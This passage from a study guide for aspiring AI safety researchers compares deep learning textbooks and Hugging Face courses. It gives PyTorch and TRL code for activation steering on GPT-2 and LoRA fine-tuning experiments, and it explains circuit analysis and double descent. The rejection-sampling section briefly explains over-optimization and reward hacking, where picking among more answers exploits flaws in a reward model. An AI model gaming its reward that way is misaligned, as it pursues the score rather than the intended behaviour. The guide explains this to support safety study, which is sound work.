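The main benefit of using one book throughout is consistency. A reader learns one set of symbols and one way of organizing code, and can compare two models without wondering whether a difference comes from the training loop. Each of the book's notebooks also contains one working example for readers to copy when starting their own projects.

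The shared code in version 1.0 has its own classes for models, data and training, which few researchers outside the book use, just as few use fastai. The training class also hides the training loop once the reader has learned how it works. A reader should therefore write at least one complete loop in plain PyTorch before moving on.

For work on language models, a reader of version 1.0.3 can leave out almost half of the first twelve chapters.

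| Chapters | Pages | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Preliminaries | 55 | Whatever is unfamiliar |
| 3–5. Linear models and multilayer networks | 135 | All of it |
| 6. Builders' guide | 29 | All of it |
| 7–8. Convolutional networks | 98 | Only the section on residual connections |
| 9–10. Recurrent networks | 91 | Only tokenization, language models and perplexity, in the first 26 pages |
| 11. Attention and transformers | 64 | All but attention in recurrent networks and transformers for images |
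| 12. Optimization | 86 | Only Adam and learning-rate schedules |

That leaves about 320 pages. At six pages an hour, including the code, they would take a little over 50 hours.

The fourth chapter is more useful than its title, "Linear Neural Networks for Classification", suggests. It discusses the size of a test set, the danger of using it repeatedly, and distribution shift, when a model meets data unlike its training data. Task B measures behaviour under a deliberate distribution shift. The number of answers needed for a standard error of s is

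n = p(1 − p) / s²

where p is the true rate. To measure a rate of 20% with a standard error of one percentage point, a learner needs 1,600 independent answers, or 200 to each of eight questions. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so the real error would be larger.

The biggest gap in version 1.0.3 is what happens after pretraining. It has no chapter on post-training, reasoning models or the study of activations. Its reinforcement learning chapter covers Markov decision processes, along with value iteration and Q-learning, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The chapter does not cover methods that directly adjust the probabilities of a model's answers, as RLHF and GRPO usually do.

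A reader who finishes the recommended pages knows the array programming needed for Task A and understands the training loop in Task B. For Task A, they would still need to learn GPT-2's design and how to change its activations. Task B would also require them to learn SFT, LoRA and how to do all of the measurement.

### Books about language models

Sebastian Raschka's *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* (2024) is a better choice for these two tasks. Readers program attention and a GPT-2-style model in PyTorch, pretrain it on a short story, and load OpenAI's published parameters into it. They can then do Task A by adding αv in one line of their own code. Later chapters cover fine-tuning, including instruction following, and an appendix covers LoRA. For Task B, readers still have to choose the data, build a matched control and judge the answers.

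By default, the book's code always picks the most likely next token, according to the summary of the pretraining chapter by its publisher, Manning. This matters in Task B because fifty samples of a model's answer to the same question would normally be identical. The learner has to switch to random sampling, which the same chapter explains.

Raschka's sequel, *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*, which Manning began releasing in 2025, starts from a small pretrained model and covers evaluation, sampling methods and reinforcement learning. He writes about newer designs in his online magazine. In May 2026, for example, he explained how recent open-weight models process long texts with fewer computing resources by sharing or compressing keys and values.

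*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) is the most up-to-date general textbook, with new drafts released in January and August 2026. The first of its three volumes now goes from tokens to transformers, pretraining and post-training. In the second, the interpretability chapter is about half finished and the agents chapter does not exist yet. Jurafsky and Martin decline to say when the book will be complete.

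*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) covers post-training in much more depth, including instruction tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning, DPO and character training, which shapes a model's personality. It assumes some quantitative background. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, keeps a free web version with code, lectures and sample answers from models at different stages.

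One of his topics, rejection sampling, is a good first method for a learner who already has SFT code. The model writes N answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the learner fine-tunes on the chosen answers. Picking from more answers raises the reward but also moves further from the original model. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from the model's usual ones is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

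which is 0.64 for four answers and 1.84 for sixteen. If the reward model has a weakness, such as a preference for long answers, picking from sixteen exploits it more than picking from four. Lambert calls this problem over-optimization, and it is closely related to reward hacking.

### General textbooks

The other well-known books serve mainly as references. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* is the easiest to learn from, with many diagrams and notebook exercises. Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* suits readers who prefer to start from probability, since two chapters on it come before the first network. In its preface, *Dive into Deep Learning* praises Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook but says it is less useful to beginners because it is so thorough, and a newcomer may find the Bishops' new book slow for the same reason.

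Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning* has two volumes, *An Introduction* and *Advanced Topics*, with more than 2,000 pages in total. Few people will read them through, but they are a good place to find a precise definition. The second volume includes a chapter on interpretability by Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez. Like Kim's CS224N lecture on the subject, it emphasizes explanations that people can use.

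*Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville appeared in 2016, before the transformer, and later findings have revised some of its theory of generalization. Its chapter on practical methodology is still worth reading for its advice on diagnosing why a network performs badly. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the book a comprehensive survey but objects that books of this kind do not connect their descriptions to code.

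| Book | Date | Free version | Level | Chapters for a safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville | 2016 | Website | Graduate | Probability and information theory; practical methodology |
| Prince | 2023 | PDF | Undergraduate | Gradients and initialization; transformers |
| Bishop and Bishop | 2024 | Website | Advanced undergraduate | Probabilities; transformers |
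| Murphy, *An Introduction* | 2022 | PDF | Graduate | Statistics; information theory |
| Murphy, *Advanced Topics* | 2023 | PDF | Research reference | Interpretability |
| Jurafsky and Martin | August 2026 draft | PDF | Undergraduate | Post-training; interpretability |
| Raschka, *Build a Large Language Model* | 2024 | Code only | Python programmers | The GPT model; instruction fine-tuning |
| Raschka, *Build a Reasoning Model* | From 2025 | Code only | Python programmers | Evaluation; reinforcement learning |
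| Lambert | July 2026 | Website | Some quantitative background | Direct alignment (DPO); over-optimization |

A recent textbook may still cover language models only briefly. Simon & Schuster's *Deep Learning with PyTorch, Second Edition* (2026) lists one chapter on how transformers work, and the largest project in its second part is a program that detects tumours. The PyTorch skills it teaches are still useful.

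### How two books explain attention

Dive into Deep Learning introduces attention through databases and distances, while Jurafsky and Martin introduce it through language. Their 2025 drafts use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where the model needs information from "chicken" to represent "it" well. They start with a simplified attention that scores two tokens by the dot product of their own vectors, then add the query, key and value matrices.

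The query and key matrices are necessary because without them, "it" would attend mostly to itself. Suppose "chicken" has the vector (2, 1) and "it" has (1, 2). The dot product of "it" with "chicken" is 4, while the dot product of "it" with itself is 5. When all vectors have the same length, no other token can score higher than the token itself. Now suppose the query matrix swaps the two entries and the key matrix leaves them unchanged. The query for "it" becomes (2, 1), which scores 5 with "chicken" and 4 with "it".

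An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning leads to the same conclusion. The reader first learns about a distance in which one matrix transforms both queries and keys, then has to name two properties that are lost when the matrices are separate. With a shared matrix, the score is the same in both directions, and a vector always matches itself best. Neither property is necessary for language, since interpreting a pronoun requires finding its noun, but interpreting the noun doesn't similarly require finding the pronoun.

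The database explanation is better for understanding the formula, because it accounts for the softmax and the √d and ends in code that the reader can test. Jurafsky and Martin give a clearer idea of what a head might be doing in a real sentence, and they describe the transformer in terms of the residual stream, as a learner needs for Task A. Someone who gets stuck on attention in one book should try the other before rereading the same pages.

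### Reading through or looking things up

Looking things up takes less time and keeps the reading relevant to a project, but people can look up only what they know they are missing. A learner who gets fifty identical answers from a model will soon search for the reason, but one whose padding hides the end of each prompt will get fifty different answers that all look plausible, and so has no reason to look anything up.

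This suggests reading straight through the parts that help a person notice mistakes, which for the two tasks are the loss, attention, tokenization, sampling and fine-tuning. Almost everything else, including value iteration and convolutional networks, can wait until a question requires it. Skycak objects that learners who fill gaps one at a time meet the material in a bad order. That objection applies mostly to the core subjects, and much less to a topic such as rejection sampling, which someone with the basics can understand from a few pages.

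Manning lists the print edition of Nathan Lambert's RLHF book at 312 pages, so someone who plans to work on post-training could reasonably read all of it. Murphy's two volumes are about seven times as long and are much better for looking things up.

AI assistants make looking things up easier. Lambert provides the whole *RLHF Book* as a single file that readers can give to a language model, so that its answers draw on the book as well as its training. Jurafsky and Martin used Claude Opus 5 to check their first eight chapters for errors, and report that it "found a lot". Textbooks that thousands of students have used can still contain errors, and so can an assistant's explanations of them. A learner can check most of the field's mathematics in both with a few lines of code and a three-token example.

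No single book covers everything the two tasks require. Raschka's first book comes closest and is the one to read from beginning to end, if the reader already knows Python. Someone who has never studied machine learning should work through the recommended chapters of Dive into Deep Learning first. After Raschka, a future interpretability researcher can read Jurafsky and Martin's half-finished chapter, and anyone planning fine-tuning experiments can read Lambert. Murphy's introductory volume is the best of these references for the statistics in Task B.

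## What do the Hugging Face courses and libraries add?

Courses such as Karpathy's explain what a language model computes, but people who experiment on open-weight models mostly use existing code. Much of it comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets and maintains free libraries for working with them. Its free courses teach those libraries.

### The courses

The LLM Course began as a course on natural language processing. According to Hugging Face's *Introduction*, it has twelve chapters of six to eight hours each, or 72 to 96 hours in total. Chapters 1 to 4 introduce the Transformers library, chapters 5 to 8 cover datasets, tokenizers and classic language tasks, and chapter 9 covers building demos. The last three cover fine-tuning, data curation and reasoning models. Sylvain Gugger, one of its authors, also co-wrote fast.ai's book with Howard, and the LLM Course likewise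 starts top-down, with a single function that runs a trained model.

A safety researcher needs only about a third of the course, namely the first three chapters and the later one on fine-tuning, which together take 24 to 32 hours. Hugging Face's *Conclusion* to the fine-tuning chapter lists chat templates, SFT, LoRA and evaluation, all of which Task B uses.

Hugging Face's *a smol course* (2024) is shorter and assumes some PyTorch and a basic understanding of transformers. The company allows three to four hours for each unit and offers free certificates. The six teaching units cover instruction tuning, evaluation, preference training, vision-language models, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. In October 2025, the course's README listed the first four as released and the last two as due by the end of the year. It describes the subject as "aligning language models for your specific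 use case", which here means post-training.

The first two units of the smol course, which cover fine-tuning and custom tests, are the quickest preparation for Task B and take six to eight hours. Neither course has a chapter or unit on activations, so a learner has to rely on the documentation for Task A. Hugging Face's *Learn* page lists several other courses, including one on deep reinforcement learning and one on agents. The agents course could help someone who plans to evaluate agents.

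### The libraries and their 2026 changes

| Library | What it does | Where the two tasks use it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Loads models and tokenizers, generates text, returns activations | Both |
| Datasets | Loads, filters and reformats training data | Task B |
| PEFT | Adds LoRA and similar small sets of trainable parameters | Task B |
| TRL | Runs SFT, DPO, GRPO and other post-training methods | Task B |
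| Accelerate | Distributes training over several processors | Task B, behind the scenes |

In January 2026, Hugging Face released version 5 of Transformers, the first major version in five years. Many older tutorials no longer work with it unchanged. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* describe hundreds of changes, of which these matter most for safety experiments:

| Change | Consequence |
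|---|---|
| `apply_chat_template` returns a dictionary instead of bare token numbers | Old code that passes the result straight to `generate` needs `generate(**inputs)` |
| Models load in the precision in which their developers saved them | Activations often have 16 bits instead of 32 |
| The arguments `load_in_4bit` and `load_in_8bit` no longer exist | Compressed models need a `quantization_config` |
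| Head masking and pruning no longer exist | Switching off an attention head requires a hook or version 4 |
| The trainer no longer looks for logging services | Loss curves stop reaching an online dashboard until the user sets `report_to` |

Hugging Face has not updated all of its documentation for the first of these changes. Examples in its *Chat templates* guide still treat the result as a bare array.

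The change in precision produces no error message. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 60 are 0.25 apart. The entries of a steering vector may be smaller than that gap, so a learner should convert activations to 32 bits before averaging. GPT-2's published parameters are 32-bit, so the problem appears only when the learner repeats Task A on a newer model.

Hugging Face also announced that it would release a new minor version every week. By September it had reached version 5.16, so the actual pace was closer to one every two weeks, which is still fast enough to break a project that takes a few months. Recording the exact version of each library with the results lets someone else repeat the experiment.

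### Task A in library steps

The learner first loads GPT-2 and reads the residual stream. This function returns one vector for each prompt:

```python
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2")

def vector(text):
    inputs = tok(text, return_tensors="pt")
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
    return out.hidden_states[6][0, 1:].mean(dim=0)
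```

In the last line, `0` selects the only prompt in the batch and `1:` leaves out its first token. The happiness vector v is the difference between the two groups' averages. GPT-2 had no chat training, so it needs no chat template.

In Hugging Face's GPT-2, each layer's output has an index in `hidden_states` one higher than the layer's own index. Entry 0 is the output of the embeddings, so GPT-2 Small's 12 layers give 13 entries. Entry 6 is the output of the sixth layer, which is `h[5]` because layers are numbered from zero. A learner who reads entry 6 and then steers at `h[6]` adds the vector one layer too late. The text may still become happier, so the mistake is easy to miss, but any comparison between layers will be mislabelled.

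To change the activations, the learner attaches a hook, which PyTorch calls each time the layer runs:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (output[0] + alpha * v,) + output[1:]
    return output + alpha * v

handle = model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(steer)
# generate the steered text here
handle.remove()
```

The `if` is necessary because some layers return the activations alone and others return a tuple with the activations first. Many tutorials use `output[0]` without checking. If the layer returns the activations alone, this selects the first prompt in the batch, and the code may steer only that one. Forgetting `handle.remove()` leaves the vector in the next "unsteered" baseline.

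Leaving out the first token is harder during generation. The model processes the whole prompt once and stores the keys and values, so it can then usually process one new token at a time. Each of these later calls has a single position, so a hook that changes only positions `1:` steers the prompt but has no effect after it.

Running the 64 prompts one at a time avoids padding. If a five-token prompt shares a batch with a twenty-token one, three quarters of the shorter prompt's positions are padding, so a plain average is mostly of meaningless vectors. If the padding is on the left, the slice `1:` removes a padding position instead of the first real token. Code that batches prompts should average only over the positions that the tokenizer's attention mask marks as real.

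### Memory and LoRA

Task B involves training, which takes much more memory than running a model. The usual method, mixed precision, does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits and keeps more precise copies where they matter. For each parameter, full fine-tuning with Adam stores:

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Parameter, 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient, 16 bits | 2 |
| Precise copy of the parameter, 32 bits | 4 |
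| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of its square | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB before activations, more than the 80 GB on an H100 processor. The precise copy is needed because each training step changes the parameters only slightly. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00024 apart. If Adam added 0.00001 to a bfloat16 parameter near 0.05, the result would round back to the old value, however many times the step was repeated.

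LoRA avoids most of this cost. For an input x, it computes

h = Wx + (s/r) B(Ax)

where W is the original matrix, r is the rank and s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, then A reduces the input to 16 numbers and B expands them to 4,096 again. The two thin matrices have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, against 16.8 million in W. Only A and B receive updates, so W needs no optimizer averages or gradients of its own.

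Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of this size. Adding LoRA to all 128 matrices creates 16.8 million trainable parameters, as many as a single one of the original matrices. At 16 bytes each, they take up 0.27 GB. The frozen model then accounts for nearly all the memory, so its precision matters most:

| Method, 7 billion parameters | Memory before activations |
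|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 112 GB |
| LoRA, frozen model in 32 bits | 28.3 GB |
| LoRA, frozen model in 16 bits | 14.3 GB |
| LoRA, frozen model in 4 bits | About 3.8 GB |

A learner can easily end up with the second row by accident because, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, TRL loads a model in 32 bits if the user gives only its name, even though Transformers now keeps the saved precision. On a graphics card with 24 GB, the 32-bit default fails, but the 16-bit version may fit. A learner who uses 4 bits should compress the control and the original model in the same way, because compression can change a model's answers.

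PEFT normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original. This allows two quick tests: switching LoRA off before training should not change the model's predictions, and B should no longer be all zeros after training.

### Task B in library steps

Chat models are trained on text in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. The chat template adds these tokens. They can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model, as Hugging Face shows with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Chat models perform far worse with the wrong tokens. In Task B, the wrong template can hide an effect, because the test questions are in a different format from the one in which the model learned its new behaviour.

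Two smaller mistakes cause similar confusion. Without `add_generation_prompt=True`, the text ends after the user's message, and the model may continue the question instead of answering it. If a learner applies the template and then tokenizes the result separately, the tokenizer may add a second start token. Letting `apply_chat_template` do both steps prevents this.

The safest dataset format has two columns, one for the prompt and one for the answer, which TRL calls the completion. With this format, TRL computes the loss on the answer alone. But many datasets store whole conversations in one column, and then the loss includes the user's words by default unless the learner sets `assistant_only_loss=True`. If a prompt had 250 tokens and its answer 50, five sixths of the tokens in the loss would come from the prompt. Comparing the model with the matched control would not reveal the mistake,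 because the control has the same prompts.

A short script then fine-tunes the model:

```python
trainer = SFTTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct",
    train_dataset=data,
    args=SFTConfig(
        learning_rate=1e-4,
        num_train_epochs=1,
        model_init_kwargs={"dtype": torch.bfloat16},
    ),
    peft_config=LoraConfig(r=16, target_modules="all-linear"),
)
trainer.train()
```

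The setting `"all-linear"` adds LoRA to nearly every large matrix, so this run trains more parameters than the attention-only example above. Naming the matrices explicitly is a good habit, because the choice of matrices may have determined the Qwen3.8-27B result. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 10⁻⁴ for LoRA, ten times the rate that Domingues and colleagues used, so a learner who finds no effect at the lower rate should try the higher one before drawing a conclusion.

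Before calling `trainer.train()`, the learner should look at what the loss covers. TRL gives the label −100 to every token it ignores, so three lines print the rest:

```python
batch = next(iter(trainer.get_train_dataloader()))
labels = batch["labels"][0]
print(tok.decode(labels[labels != -100]))
```

Here `tok` is the Qwen model's tokenizer. The output should contain only the answer and the token that ends it. In the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a reply recommends the same kind of check because a run can finish normally even when the loss is computed on the wrong tokens. Another thread, *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, covers the related mistake of assuming that code that ignores padding automatically ignores the prompt too.

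Some models have no padding token, and a common fix is to pad with the token that marks the end of an answer. If the training code then ignores every copy of that token, the model never learns to stop, and its answers run on to the length limit. A judge might score such answers as incoherent, which would remove them from the count of misaligned ones.

For generation, the padding has to be on the left (`tok.padding_side = "left"`). The learner also has to check the sampling settings, because developers often publish a model with defaults that `generate` applies automatically. One of these, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. In the three-token example from the mathematics section, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, a top-p of 0.8 would remove the third token. To sample from the full distribution, the learner needs `top_p=1.0` and `top_k=0`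 as well as a temperature of 1.

PEFT can turn off the LoRA matrices inside a `with model.disable_adapter():` block, so one script can prompt both the fine-tuned and original models with the same template and sampling settings. This removes several accidental differences between their answers.

The libraries help least with scoring. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that an early attempt at a general interface for judges "was never really used". The learner has to write the judge's instructions, extract two numbers from each reply and decide what to do when the judge gives no number. If the learner saves every answer and reply, they can check the judge by reading a sample.

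### Where research tools take over

Transformers can return activations, but its main purpose is to run models. Each model family names its layers differently, so a hook written for GPT-2 fails on Llama. TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created for mechanistic interpretability, gives the activations standard names. The vector from Task A, entry 6 of `hidden_states`, is called `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens. The library can also save every activation from a run with one command, and it has hooks for individual attention heads.

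The original TransformerLens loader rewrites GPT-2's parameters by default so that the entries of every residual stream vector average zero. This doesn't change GPT-2's predictions, because its normalization subtracts that average. But the activations no longer match those from the Transformers library, so a learner should not compare vectors from the two libraries directly.

nnsight, another interpretability library, takes the opposite approach and works on the Hugging Face model itself. The researcher writes the changes to the activations inside a block of ordinary Python code. nnsight can also send the experiment to a remote server, which gives people without large processors access to the insides of large models.

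vLLM is a program for generating text quickly. It starts a new answer as soon as another one finishes, instead of waiting for the whole batch. Suppose a learner samples 50 answers to each of eight questions from the original model, three fine-tuned copies and three controls. That makes 2,800 answers, which would take about 45 minutes one at a time at the ideal speed worked out for CS336, and much less in batches. Transformers is fast enough for this. vLLM becomes worth learning when a project has dozens of models or thousands of questions, though its speed comes partly from optimized code that makes activations harder to reach.

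Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a tool for running evaluations. The researcher supplies a dataset, a procedure for getting answers and a scorer. Inspect then repeats each question as often as required and logs everything. Its ready-made scorers mostly mark answers as right or wrong, so the two scales in Task B require a short custom scorer. A plain script would also be enough for one small experiment, but many organisations that test models use Inspect, and its logs make individual answers easy to read.

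For fine-tuning itself, a beginner is unlikely to outgrow TRL soon. Hugging Face counts more than 75 post-training methods in it. In Hugging Face's comparison with eight other libraries, some suit very large models better, but several require much more setup than TRL, which runs on a single processor.

### Does using libraries hide how models work?

A person can complete most of Task B with the code above without knowing what attention is. The course material sometimes presents this as a benefit. *Hugging Face A Smol Course* (2026), a copy of the smol course, introduces the library's simplest function by telling readers that "you won't even need to know the chat template format". That is fine for building a chatbot, but someone measuring behaviour needs to know exactly what text the model received. Surprisingly, if a conversation ends with an assistant message, the function continues that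 message instead of starting a new one, as Hugging Face explains.

The courses partly address the objection. Hugging Face's *Introduction* to chapter 3 lists a custom training loop as well as the ready-made trainer, so learners see what the trainer replaces. The TRL developers also write out each training method separately, even when this means repeating code. Hugging Face describes large parts of GRPO and a related method, RLOO, as duplicates "almost line for line". A learner can therefore find GRPO's advantage calculation in one file.

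Bugs in a hand-written training loop may go unnoticed because only one person has used it. People download TRL about 3 million times a month, and many of them report bugs. Popular code can still be wrong, as with the KL penalty, so it helps to finish Karpathy's GPT lecture or the first CS336 assignment before the smol course.

In March 2026, Hugging Face wrote that training is "still too often driven by vibes" and planned automatic warnings for problems such as all the answers in a GRPO group earning nearly the same reward. A beginner could act on that warning without knowing the formula. But no library can detect that a dataset contains the wrong kind of bad advice, or that a steering vector encodes prompt length.

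## What still holds from courses made before the transformer?

Most of what a 2016 lecture explains about gradients is still correct, even though changes to the language-model libraries in 2026 broke many recent tutorials. A typical deep learning course from 2015 to 2018 spent much of its time on images and convolutional networks, then turned to recurrent networks for text. The 2017 recordings of CS231n and the original version of Ng's Deep Learning Specialization fit this pattern. Safety researchers still use a good deal of this material, but they can skip some of it, and a few of its lessons are now misleading.

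### What carries over

| Older topic | Why it still applies |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The chain rule works the same way in any architecture |
| Optimizers | AdamW is a small change to Adam, which dates from 2014 |
| Initialization | Activations still grow or shrink from layer to layer if the starting scale is wrong |
| Residual connections | They became the transformer's residual stream |
| Held-out data | Task B needs test questions that are absent from the training data |
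| Overfitting | Many passes over a small fine-tuning dataset can make a model memorize it |
| Adversarial examples | Attackers still use gradients to find inputs that change a model's behaviour |
| Distribution shift | Emergent misalignment appears on questions unlike the training data |

Choosing the scale of a network's initial weights takes only simple arithmetic. If a layer adds up 768 independent inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with standard deviation s, the output's standard deviation is s√768 times that of the inputs. With s = 1, one layer multiplies the scale by about 28 and two layers by 768. Setting s to 1/√768, or 0.036, keeps the scale constant. GPT-2 Small adds 24 outputs to its residual stream, two in each of its 12 layers. If each had a variance of 1, they would add 24 to the stream's variance, so OpenAI divided the initial weights of the matrices that produce these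 outputs by √24.

Residual connections came from image networks in 2015. They make a layer compute x + f(x), which has a slope of 1 + f′(x). If f′ were 0.1 at each of 24 layers, the gradient would shrink to 10⁻²⁴ of its size without the connections and grow about tenfold with them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) traces the residual stream to these image networks and to the older LSTM, a recurrent design. It also notes that residual image networks apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself, whereas a transformer's stream is a plain sum, which makes it easier to work out what each layer contributed.

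### How circuit analysis moved from images to text

Circuit analysis is the attempt to read an algorithm from a network's weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Zoom In* (2020) with InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They proposed that networks contain meaningful features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations, and that the weights connect these features into circuits. They also suggested that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

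One of their examples is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. The researchers looked at the photographs that activated a neuron most and tested it on artificial curves. When they rotated an image, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started. They then read the weights and found that the 5 by 5 grid connecting an earlier curve detector to a later one has positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds when there is a matching piece of curve at each point. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to this explanation and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

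Elhage and colleagues tried to do the same for transformers, starting with models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. They concluded that the approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. A convolution's grid of weights is fixed after training, so a researcher can see which neighbouring positions matter, whereas an attention head selects different positions for each text.

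"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" separates where a head reads from, which is determined by the product of the query and key matrices, from what it copies, which is determined by the product of the value and output matrices. Multiplying this second product by the token vectors on one side and the network's last matrix on the other gives a table of how much attending to any token raises the score of every other token. In GPT-2 this table would have about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank would be at most 64.

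The main discovery was the induction head, which continues repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and the model has just read "Harry" again:

1. A head in the first layer adds information about each token's predecessor to its vector. The vector for "Potter" now records that "Harry" came before it.
2. At the second "Harry", a head in the second layer searches for tokens whose predecessor was "Harry", and finds "Potter".
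3. This head copies "Potter" into the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. Statistics about which words usually follow each other don't help there, but the heads still attended to the right places. This is the same kind of test as the one with artificial curves.

Most of the ideas from the vision work still apply to transformers, including features as directions, circuits as connections between them, and looking at the inputs that activate a feature most. An obstacle also remains, which is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues had found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In another case, one layer had a clear car detector, and the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs. If two neurons with five meanings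 each are connected, the weight between them may represent 25 different relationships.

Researchers now mostly look for directions in a model's activations instead of analyzing individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues had little success in explaining the neurons in feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the residual stream has no natural axes. Visualizing a feature by gradient steps is also harder with text, because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. The claim that circuits recur across networks was first based on anecdotal evidence from a few vision models. Induction heads support the claim, since they also form in large language models.

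### What a newcomer rarely needs

Older courses taught students to calculate the size of a convolutional layer's output:

(W − F + 2P) / S + 1

Here W is the width of the image, F the width of the filter, P the padding on each side and S the step between positions. A 5-pixel filter that moves one pixel at a time across an unpadded 32-pixel image gives 28 outputs. A language model normally keeps the same number of positions from the first layer to the last, so this formula rarely comes up. Convolution is still useful to understand, because an attention head that always reads the previous token is a simple convolution. The first step of the induction circuit uses such a head.

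LSTM gates control a memory c that the network updates at each token:

c ← f · c + i · g

where g is new information and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. With f at 0.9, only 0.5% of the original memory is left after 50 tokens. A transformer can read the old token directly, which is one reason LSTMs have almost disappeared from language modelling. However, many hybrid language models replace some attention layers with recurrent layers that use gates, so someone who studies one of those may have to come back to this topic.

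Hand-built features, such as counts of edge directions in an image or of words in a document, are rarely necessary now because networks learn better ones. The simple classifiers that researchers trained on those features are still common, and one trained on a network's activations is called a linear probe.

### Batch and layer normalization

Batch normalization was a standard topic in these courses because it made deep networks much less sensitive to their starting scale. It uses the same formula as layer normalization, but it takes the mean and standard deviation of each entry across all the examples in the batch, whereas layer normalization takes them across the entries of a single vector. For a batch that contains (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), the results before the learned scale and shift are:

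| Method | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | (−1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Layer normalization | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) |

Replacing the second vector with (0, 0, 0) makes batch normalization turn the first into (1, 1, 1), even though the first hasn't changed. Layer normalization gives the first vector the same result as before.

Language models use layer normalization, or its simpler variant RMSNorm, largely because neither depends on the other examples in the batch. Texts differ in length, so an average over a batch would cover few texts at late positions, or would include padding. If the average also covered the positions within a text, each token's vector would contain some information about later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. During generation, a model may process a single token of a single text, which leaves nothing to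 average over. Batch normalization handles this by storing running averages during training and using them afterwards, so the network's calculation changes once training ends. In Task A, a happy prompt has the same activations, apart from rounding, whether the learner runs it alone or with 31 others, as long as the code handles padding correctly.

Batch normalization makes a trained network easier to analyse. Its stored averages no longer change after training, so a researcher can merge them into the neighbouring weights. For example, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, w(x − 2)/4 equals (w/4)x − w/2. In layer normalization, the divisor depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues note that everything except this division can be merged into the weights, and they leave layer normalization out of their small models for simplicity.

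### The U-shaped curve and double descent

Many older courses include a U-shaped graph of test error against model size. Error falls at first because a larger model can represent more of the pattern in the data, then rises because the model also fits the noise. According to one standard textbook, a model that makes no mistakes on its training examples has overfitted them and will usually predict poorly.

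Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that test error can fall a second time. In one experiment, they fitted weighted sums of random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error followed the U-shaped curve, then peaked at 10,000 features. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, the model could only just fit every training example and had no predictive ability. With more features, error fell below its earlier minimum. The same pattern appeared in random forests and small neural networks. For 4,000 images in ten classes, the networks' threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or only 50 hidden neurons.

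Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n training examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, the labels contain noise with a variance of 1, and the model has d parameters. If several settings fit the data perfectly, the learner picks the one with the smallest weights. The noise then adds this much to the average squared error on new data:

d / (n − d − 1) if d < n − 1, and n / (d − n − 1) if d > n + 1

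For 100 examples, this gives:

| Parameters | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

Near 100 parameters, there is essentially one way to fit the data, and it requires extreme weights because it must fit the noise too. With 1,000 parameters there are many ways, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the effect of the noise thinly across them. The total error doesn't necessarily fall as far as the error from noise, because choosing small weights also weakens the model's estimate of the true pattern.

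In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested much larger networks. They trained image classifiers of different widths for up to 4,000 passes through the data, often after changing 10% to 20% of the labels at random, and also trained transformers to translate. Test error peaked near the interpolation threshold in many of these settings, and label noise made the peak higher. Some large networks also got worse and then better during a single training run. For some sizes of transformer, 18,000 training sentences gave worse results than 4,000, because the extra data moved the threshold closer to that size. They therefore measured complexity by the number of examples a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, which depends on training time as well as parameters. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a post from the alignment community on the day the paper was released,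 called double descent one of the most surprising recent results in the field.

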